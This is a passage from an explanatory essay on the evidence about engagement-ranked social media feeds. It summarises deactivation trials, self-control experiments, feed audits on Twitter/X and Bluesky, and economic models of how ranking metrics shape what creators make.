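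These experiments measure different things, and most measure something closer to the value of the whole service than the value of extra time on it. A person can be glad that YouTube exists and still wish she had stopped watching at ten o'clock. In economists' terms, the average value of her time on YouTube is high, but the marginal value, that of the last half hour, is negative. A company that tries to raise watch time or user retention wants people to watch longer and visit more often than they already do, so only the marginal value shows whether that objective serves them.

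### What happens when people leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In a sample of 1,637 people, those who left reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ). Afterwards, those who left also asked for less money to stay off Facebook than they had at first, which suggests that their original demand partly reflected habit.

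*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial, about 20 times larger, led by two of these economists. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. After the election, people reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Meta staff took part in the research, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

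The five extra weeks improved a combined score for the three feelings by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result missed the team's threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. The Facebook improvement would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. For happiness alone, the Facebook effect is equivalent to five people in every 100 going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", with no change in the other 95. It is about 22% of the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training.

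Even this small gain may not be entirely due to leaving social media. People knew they were in an experiment about giving it up, and some may have reported the benefit they thought the researchers expected. The researchers had the control group leave for a week partly to reduce this problem, but could not rule it out. The people who stayed away longer also earned $125 more, which may have cheered some of them up.

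Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them had been willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who would have refused that offer, whether because they benefit a lot from Facebook or because they find it especially hard to give up.

The trial was also a poor test of spending less time on feeds, because users who left spent most of the freed time on other apps. Facebook users who left spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only nine fewer on all their phone apps. Instagram users who left spent 20 fewer minutes a day on Instagram, with no clear fall in their total. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of YouTube, TikTok, web browsing and other apps. If an hour on any of these has much the same effect on mood, replacing one with another would make little difference,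 even if they were all bad for people.

Smaller trials have produced larger and more varied results. Allcott and his co-authors found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations and averaged 0.11, with more weight on the more precise results. Both extremes came from trials with about 150 people or fewer. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials of cutting down or abstaining. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, it estimated that depressive symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 60th percentile.

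Those ten trials had 1,491 participants in total, about a twentieth of the number who finished the Facebook and Instagram trial, and their results varied more than chance would explain. But many of their participants cut back on social media as a whole, which may improve mood more than swapping one app for another. However, *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* reports no significant improvement in young adults who were heavy users and cut back. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also describes earlier results on well-being as mixed.

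On average, people seem to feel slightly better without these apps, or at least no worse. This weakens the case for treating time spent as a sign of happiness, but it does not support the claim that social media makes most adults miserable.

An average can also hide a badly affected minority. If leaving improved mood by 0.8 standard deviations for 5% of users and by 0.02 for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.059, almost exactly the Facebook result. The large trial found no significant difference between people with above-average and below-average use, but that comparison would not reveal a problem confined to a small group of the heaviest users. The clearest gain was 0.111 standard deviations, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The trial included nobody under 18, the group at the centre of the American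 lawsuits.

### Why people demand money to leave and then feel better

Everyone in the large trial wanted payment to leave, and those who stayed away longest felt slightly better on average. Defenders of the platforms can cite the demand for payment as evidence that people value using them, while critics can cite the mood survey as evidence that people feel better without them. Both measures can be accurate, because people can want things that don't improve their mood.

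Suppose a woman sings in a choir that announces its rehearsals in a Facebook group. She asks for $50 to leave Facebook for a month because she would miss some rehearsals. She does miss two, but she also stops comparing her holidays with other people's and feels a little more cheerful. Her answer to a mood survey would reflect the relief but might barely reflect the missed rehearsals. The 2020 experiment found a similar loss, since people who left Facebook knew less about the news afterwards. Someone who values being informed could reasonably decide that this outweighed a small improvement in mood.

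The user may also have misjudged what leaving the platform would be like. If so, the mood survey is better evidence than the price she named beforehand. Neither the survey nor the price alone can show whether she made a mistake or cared about something the survey did not cover.

### What people would pay for everyone to leave

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated the value of using a platform from the value of having it exist. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, first if they left alone, then if the researchers also asked other students at their university to leave. Finally, the students priced a deactivation covering all participating students at their university, including themselves.

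| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| The student, while others are also asked to leave | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| All participating students at the university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In the first two cases, a student who leaves may still be cut off from friends who stay. In the third, the student compares a campus that has the platform with one that largely does not. Bursztyn and his co-authors call it a "product market trap" when many people use a product they would prefer did not exist. On this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were in that position. When asked why they stayed, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

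The students had a financial reason to answer honestly because the researchers could carry out their choices. But the researchers would carry out the campus-wide version only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. An earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), reports that participants put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, so doubts that the plan would go ahead probably don't explain the result. A general dislike of phones probably doesn't explain it either, since students still placed a high value on map apps when the researchers asked about them in the same way.

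The 60% estimate for the share of users in a trap is uncertain. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the share was 57%, higher than the 46% implied by the payments. Four weeks without an app on one campus differs from a world that never had it, and some students may have liked a collective break without wanting TikTok to disappear. The results may also differ for older people, and for users who mostly watch strangers' videos and have few friends on the app.

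Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that users must value an app highly if they demand a lot of money to leave it. The same TikTok users who demanded $55 to leave alone would on average have paid to remove the app from their campus. The experiment also casts doubt on return visits as a measure of value. A student who opens Instagram every day to avoid being left out looks the same in the company's data as one who opens it because she enjoys it. She need not be impulsive or mistaken about her own interests, because she would lose something by leaving alone.

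Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life worse for people who do not use their products. Their example is the iPhone's green message bubbles, which show iPhone users when they are texting someone with another kind of phone, and so attach a stigma to not owning an iPhone. The experiment did not test whether TikTok or Instagram does this on purpose.

It also measured the value of having the platforms at all. A student might wish TikTok didn't exist but enjoy every minute she spends on it, given that everyone else has it. To find out whether extra minutes help or harm her, researchers have to change how long she spends there without making her quit the platform.

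### The minutes people would rather not spend

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, came closest to doing this. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. They also gave a separately chosen random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most users could not immediately override a limit they had reached.

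People offered $2.50 for each hour they gave up cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so they evidently valued those minutes at less than that rate. They kept roughly 88 minutes a day that they could have given up at the same rate, so they presumably valued that time more, a difference that a single average would hide.

The limits are better evidence than the payment that people had wanted to spend less time on the apps. Someone paid to cut back may give up an hour she enjoys if the money is good enough, but nobody was paid to use the limits. They reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of those offered the tool were still using limits that restricted them in the final weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is only 20 cents a day, but someone who had no trouble stopping would have no reason to pay anything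 to restrict herself.

The economists estimated from these results that 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total, came from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. The estimate is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed because it includes the effect of habit. After the payments ended, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. If using an app less today makes it easier to use it less next month, permanently removing overuse should eventually reduce use by more than it does at first.

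Unlike the measured 22 minutes, the 48-minute estimate depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. If habits add as much to use as the model implies, the effect of the limits might have been expected to grow over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The economists suggest people may have lost some motivation. They also note that most of the other assumptions they tried gave estimates larger than 48 minutes. A cautious reading is that self-control problems caused between a sixth and a third of these people's use.

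A plan made in advance is not necessarily wiser than a choice made in the moment, as critics of the two-selves model argued. This objection is weaker here because people could have loosened their limits for the next day whenever they liked, and most kept them for months. But the surveys had encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the economists think that offering the tool without this encouragement would have had a smaller effect.

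*Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. That is about $80 per user per year, or 27 cents for each hour of overuse. The paper also cites estimates that each large platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users, after subtracting anything they pay for it, which is roughly $200 to $1,200 each if divided among the same number of people. So a platform can benefit its users overall even though they would be better off using it less.

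The effect on well-being was again small. People whom the researchers paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. With the limits, the overall score was 0.04 standard deviations higher, which could also have been chance. People had used the apps less for at most six weeks when they were surveyed, so the results cannot show what a year of lower use would do.

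Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of people but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they did not want to change how much they used their phones, and for many of them time spent may be a fair guide to value, as the platforms' defenders argue. For the 13%, a system that counts every minute as a success will be badly wrong about what they want. This is the strongest experimental support for the view that platforms misjudge what users want when they infer it from behaviour, and it does not depend on any company acting in bad faith.

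If self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on a platform funded by advertising, eliminating those problems would cut its advertising revenue by about the same proportion, provided nothing else changed. The company therefore has a strong reason to leave overuse alone. These experiments observed only users, so they can't show whether any company did so for that reason. Establishing that would require internal documents and testimony.

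### Extra minutes from a better feed

Even the limits experiment does not fully test what happens when a company tries to raise watch time. It reduced the time people spent on the apps as they were in 2020, while a company increases that time by changing its product. As in the model of impulse, the added time may come from better videos or from features that make it harder to stop.

Allcott and colleagues use what people would choose in advance to distinguish a merely entertaining feature from one that makes it harder to stop. People will want to allow themselves more time in future if the feature is merely entertaining, and to restrict themselves if it makes stopping harder. A company could test this by giving a new feature to a random half of the users who set limits. Suppose it raised their viewing from 60 minutes a day to 70. If they then raised their limits for the following week to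 70 minutes, the feature would probably have made the service better. If they lowered them to 50, it would probably have worsened their self-control problems. Watch time would rise by ten minutes in either case, at least until the new limits took effect.

This kind of test would be most useful for short videos, which have spread across the large platforms since 2020. If Meta had let both groups in its Reels test set limits for the following week, it could have learned how much of the extra time people wanted to spend.

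## Does ranking by engagement show people what they say they want?

Limits on screen time show how long people want to spend on a platform, but not what they want to see there. To study that, researchers have compared feeds that rank by engagement with other feeds. Their results are relevant to three claims that people often confuse: that feeds ranked by engagement differ from what users say they want, that these feeds change users' opinions or moods, and that users would spend less time with any other feed. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, someone might see many posts she doesn't want to see without changing her opinions, and she might spend just as long on the platform if those posts disappeared.

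### What users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used it at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through the tweets in random order, judged how angry or happy each author seemed, described how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

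The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the tweets the algorithm chose and the chronological tweets. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
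| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row shows that, overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so ranking probably improved the selection on subjects other than politics. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological selection. Even so, Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

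The researchers then built a third feed from each person's answers, using the ten tweets out of roughly twenty that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common.

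The audit of Facebook's feed had found the reverse for race, where users' answers were less biased than the ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race. As a partial remedy, they broke ties between equally rated tweets by picking the one without hostility, which sharply reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. Their pool of tweets was very small, though, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from political opponents.

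### Values and replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked about users' values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, then worked out which values made a post from an account the person followed more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

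They compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values. On their scale, 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The posts of followed accounts scored 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that the algorithm boosted scored −0.15, which means that the feed leaned slightly towards values people ranked lower. It favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and held back posts about caring for others and protecting nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly found no correlation between the order of people's existing feeds and the order they got by ranking posts according to values they chose.

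To find the cause, the researchers examined how people engaged with posts. Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies scored −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, apparently because people often reply to argue. The paper found that people were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with, so Stanford HAI's news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) is too broad in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with.

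Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions the researchers recorded, but under Twitter's 2023 weights each counted for 27 likes. Suppose a user called Maya cares about wildlife. She sees 100 posts about animal rescue, likes ten and replies to none. She also sees 100 posts mocking conservationists, likes none and replies to three of them to object. If the system predicts that she will go on behaving this way, the two kinds of post score:

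- animal rescue: 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05
- mockery: 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.405

The mockery scores eight times as high, although Maya approved of ten rescue posts and no mocking ones. The system predicts that she will reply, but her reasons for replying don't affect the score.

Epstein and his co-authors describe a runaway loop in which angry replies bring more of the same posts, which lead to more angry replies. In the example, if Maya keeps replying to three mocking posts in every 100, her feed will stay bad but need not get worse. It gets steadily worse only if seeing more mockery makes her reply to a larger share of it. The study compared feeds with what people did over the next 24 hours, which is too short to show such growth.

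The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, and they write that the mechanism still needs causal testing. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offers some support. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". Bier added that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the weights X published in August, the ratio between replies to friends' posts and other replies is four to one.

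The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. When the team repeated the study, the scores were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the algorithm may have suited Republicans slightly. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better. They suggest that Democrats therefore see more posts they object to, reply to them, and are then shown more of them. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know whether the cause was the amount of right-wing content or a difference in how the two groups react. If the cause is the amount of right-wing content, a feed that favours whatever is popular on X would suit Republicans better even if Democrats never replied.

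Republican and Democratic users both thought the algorithm favoured posts that matched their values, though Democrats thought it did so only slightly. People may therefore not complain when their feed doesn't match their values.

### Are stated values only aspirations?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that, when asked what they want, people describe the person they would like to be. This is a good objection to the values study, because its questionnaire asked about values in general. A nurse who values caring may still want jokes in the evening after looking after people all day. People may also want to read views they reject. Epstein himself expects that many do, and he warns that feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers.

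The objection is weaker against the Twitter audit, which asked people about actual tweets. People trying to sound better than they are would have been unlikely to ask for about as many attacks on their opponents as the algorithm showed them. Stated values also predicted whom people followed and what they liked and reposted, and an aspiration that guides those choices is hard to tell apart from a preference. However, follows and reposts are public, so some may be meant to impress others.

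*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted to read with one that recommended what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt that their time was less well spent, would pay less for the service and were less inclined to use it again. Their reluctance to return should matter to a company that cares about user retention, although it is only a stated preference. A platform that served only ideal preferences would also take away some of the enjoyment people got from the first algorithm.

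### How the feed changes its readers

The best evidence on opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, which is X's default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one. The effect of the assigned feed depended on which feed people had used before.

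| Outcome | Kept chronological | Moved to algorithmic | Kept algorithmic | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised use and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative. Turning it off did neither to a statistically significant degree. The researchers think the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. People new to it began to follow conservative activists.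 By the end, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

This would help to explain a well-known set of results from 2023. Academics working with Meta had moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 American election. People used the apps less and saw different political content, but their attitudes did not measurably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that related experiments, which removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarisation. All these trials took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, so they could not show what effect it had when those people first started using it. Defenders of the platforms could still fairly cite the trials as evidence that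 ranking matters little to politics. The Twitter audit may also understate the algorithm's influence, because its chronological tweets came from accounts that people may have found through the algorithm.

People who choose a chronological feed also differ from those who keep the default. In the X experiment, they were older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they could not rule out differences in personality. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinion. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties or people's well-being.

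More targeted changes to a feed can affect that hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding such posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. While people were scrolling, their anger fell by about five points out of 100 when these posts were moved down and rose by about as much when they were added, but a survey afterwards showed no significant difference in emotions.

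Another team wrote its own engagement algorithm for Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds, and tested it on 2,000 Americans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in a chronological one before the vote, and nearly 80% more common after it. Users came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but what they posted, liked and shared did not change significantly. So over several weeks, ranking seems to affect what people see and how they judge others more than how they behave.

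### Would people use a different feed less?

The largest drop in use occurred in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok (Kalra, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, 2025). When random posts replaced the ranked feed for a month, people saw 27% less toxic content, meaning hateful posts about minorities, and spent 35% less time on the app. This shows that users value personalised ranking highly or that it is very effective at keeping them on the app, but few critics are asking for a random feed. The experiment also gives some support to the view that hateful content meets an existing demand, because people shared fewer toxic posts in total but a larger proportion of the ones they saw.

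Hiding toxic posts can reduce the time people spend on a platform and the number of adverts they see there. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues gave 742 people a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, it hid rude or abusive text for six weeks, which removed about 7% of the posts and comments they would have seen. This group spent 1.3 minutes a day (9%) less on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer adverts. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic content when its rivals don't may therefore lose part of its audience to them.

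In a separate survey of 4,120 people, the researchers tested whether people valued the toxic posts they engaged with, as revealed preference would imply. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, without being paid to. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read more posts of the same kind. People seemed to want more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but not for posts that merely contained swearing, which they found more entertaining. The evidence on hateful posts is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people can't resist looking at quarrels they would rather not have come across.

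However, a later trial by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks made them feel worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness also rose, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big creators and organisations. The researchers suggest that people can still learn what their friends care about from a friend's rude post. If so, some of the time people spend on toxic posts reflects a social need, and critics should not count all of it as wasted.

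The result needs replicating because it comes from a small sample and contradicts what most people would expect. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a larger, six-month trial of 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative rankings, only one of which moved toxic posts down the feed, and it did not hide them. On average, the new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between the parties fell slightly. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing feed is not always the best available compromise between profit and the public good.

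Users whose feeds were changed in ways that researchers thought better for them reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms overall, mainly in the groups whose feeds gained news stories or posts that challenged political stereotypes. In the Bluesky trial, however, the third feed limited the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters, and after the election people enjoyed the platform more with it than with the engagement feed.

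How much use falls may also depend on which measure researchers choose. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent or in the rate at which people liked posts. ScienceBlog and The Decoder, describing the published version, say that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw.

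Apart from the random feed in India, the measured losses were at most a few minutes a day, and on X there was a gain. None of these trials shows whether people would eventually leave a platform that ranked differently for everyone. The researchers changed the feeds of only a limited group, so creators had no reason to change what they posted.

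## How engagement metrics change what it pays to make

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone, it also changes which videos are worth making. Its working objective therefore affects which videos get made, as well as the order in which people see them.

Creators can't easily ignore the ranking, because they share a limited amount of attention. Suppose people spend a million minutes a day on a platform and each minute earns the creator one cent. The average daily income from this $10,000 falls from $100 with 100 creators to $10 with 1,000, and at $10 a day few of them can afford much research or a second camera.

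*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models creators competing for a fixed pool of rewards like this one. If creators could keep joining without limit, average quality would fall towards zero, because each would have almost nothing to spend. Under many ways of sharing the pool, established creators prevent this because their work is already good enough that a newcomer with the same costs cannot expect a profit. The model assumes that rewards depend on quality, but real platforms rank by predicted behaviour, so a creator can also gain viewers by finding an easy way to raise the metric.

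### Effort moves to whatever the platform measures

If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may teach more of the basic skills tested and less creative thinking and writing, which are harder to score. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed more generally that when people divide limited effort between several tasks, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes an employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this can explain why a freelance writer might earn a fee per word while a staff reporter at the same publication gets a salary.

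A creator who lives on views is in the freelance writer's position. Suppose she has ten hours to make a video. She can spend them on quality, such as research and filming, or on tricks, such as a misleading thumbnail and false cliffhangers. The first hour of either helps more than the tenth. If Q is the number of hours she spends on quality and T the number she spends on tricks, two possible metrics are

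clicks = 1,000 × (√Q + 2√T)

minutes that viewers rate highly = 1,000 × (2√Q + √T)

| Hours on quality | Hours on tricks | Clicks | Highly rated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3,162 | 6,325 |
| 8 | 2 | 5,657 | 7,071 |
| 5 | 5 | 6,708 | 6,708 |
| 2 | 8 | 7,071 | 5,657 |
| 0 | 10 | 6,325 | 3,162 |

A creator with ten hours to spend has a reason to put two into quality and eight into tricks if the platform ranks by clicks. If it ranks by highly rated minutes, she has a reason to do the reverse, even though her skills and audience are the same. If she spends eight hours on quality when the platform ranks by clicks, she gets 20% fewer clicks than she could have had, and a rival who follows the metric will rank above her.

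Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. A platform that cannot measure quality may still be able to detect some tricks. If it halves their effect, so that clicks = 1,000 × (√Q + √T), the creator gets the most clicks by spending five hours on quality and five on tricks. That is three more hours on quality than before, although the platform still doesn't measure it.

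### Why good videos also have clickbait titles

The ten-hour example leaves out viewers' reactions to the tricks. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add viewers who refuse to watch if the tricks spoil a video too much. In a simple version of their model,

viewer's benefit = quality − tricks ÷ tolerance + baseline

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks, where γ is less than 1

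Tolerance is how well a viewer puts up with tricks, and the baseline is what she would get from a video made with no effort. Because γ is less than 1, raising engagement takes less effort with tricks than with quality. Several creators each make one video, and the platform then shows each viewer the one with the highest engagement among those at least as good for her as doing something else. A creator earns one unit if the platform shows their video to every viewer, and proportionally less for a smaller share of viewers.

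If tolerance and the baseline are both 1, a creator can add one unit of tricks to an effortless video before viewers refuse it. Each further unit of tricks requires another unit of quality. Creators therefore add quality partly so that viewers will put up with more tricks, and the videos with the most tricks are also those with the most quality. Immorlica and her co-authors prove that this pattern holds whenever viewers all have the same tolerance and tricks take creators some effort or money. It would explain why a carefully made documentary can have a lurid title.

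The researchers looked for the same pattern in survey answers from the Twitter audit, using the tweet author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, there was essentially no correlation. This is weak support, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like an angry tweet because it is angry.

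The model also predicts that viewers get higher-quality videos when tricks are cheaper. Suppose tolerance is 1 and the baseline is zero, so viewers accept no more tricks than quality. Competition pushes the most ambitious creators to spend the full unit they could earn. If tricks are free, that buys one unit of quality, accompanied by one unit of tricks. If tricks cost half as much as quality, it buys only two-thirds of a unit of each. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit them. In this example, though, the viewer's benefit is zero either way, because the tricks cancel out the quality.

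### When engagement ranking does worse than chance

The paper compares engagement ranking with recommending videos at random from those a viewer would accept. Random recommendations give creators no reason to add tricks, but also no reason to make videos better than viewers require. Under this system, if the baseline is 1, creators put no effort into their videos and viewers get a benefit of 1 from each. If the platform ranks by engagement instead and tricks are free, creators add them until viewers get no benefit.

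When all viewers have the same tolerance, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random recommendations if the baseline is above zero. If the baseline is zero or below, viewers get no benefit from either. A friend's holiday snaps might have a positive baseline, because people enjoy them however little effort went into them, but a lecture on tax law that took no effort probably does not.

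Engagement ranking can serve viewers better than random recommendations when their tolerance for tricks differs, provided it doesn't differ too much. If a video has two units of quality, three of tricks and a baseline of 1, a viewer with a tolerance of 1 gets no net benefit from it, while one with a tolerance of 2 gets 1.5. Creators who want to keep the less tolerant viewer have to limit their tricks, which benefits the more tolerant viewer.

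Wider differences among viewers can hurt the platform too. If viewers fall into ten very different groups, a creator may have to aim at one of them and can expect to win only about a tenth of the audience, so it is worth investing only about a tenth as much in quality. Immorlica and her co-authors construct a case of this kind in which ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. A company interested only in engagement could then have a reason to survey viewers about quality, even if the answers were imprecise.

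The model predicts what creators would make once they had adjusted to a different ranking. The month-long trial of a random feed in India does not test these predictions, because the feed drew on posts that creators had made for the ordinary ranking.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) gives a reason to keep rewarding creators with attention. In its model, creators work only to gain an audience. A platform funded by advertising does best to show people some videos that are not worth their time, such as an excellent football video shown to a cooking fan, because the extra audience encourages talented creators to improve what everyone else sees.

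### Whether viewers can tell the difference

Immorlica and colleagues assume that viewers know without effort whether a video is worth watching. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*. In their model, creators choose high or low effort and earn the same for every view. Viewers either choose carefully, which takes time and trouble, or watch whatever comes up. Both groups gradually move towards whichever option leaves them better off.

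The most that a viewer can gain by choosing carefully is

m × σ × (1 − σ) × (benefit of a good video − benefit of a poor one)

where m is the number of videos and σ is the share of them that she has time to watch. If this is less than the cost of choosing, careful viewers disappear, and creators then have no reason to make an effort. Suppose there are 20 videos, she has time for ten, and a good one is worth one unit more to her than a poor one. She can gain at most 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 5. If choosing carefully costs her 10, quality collapses, however much creators earn per view.

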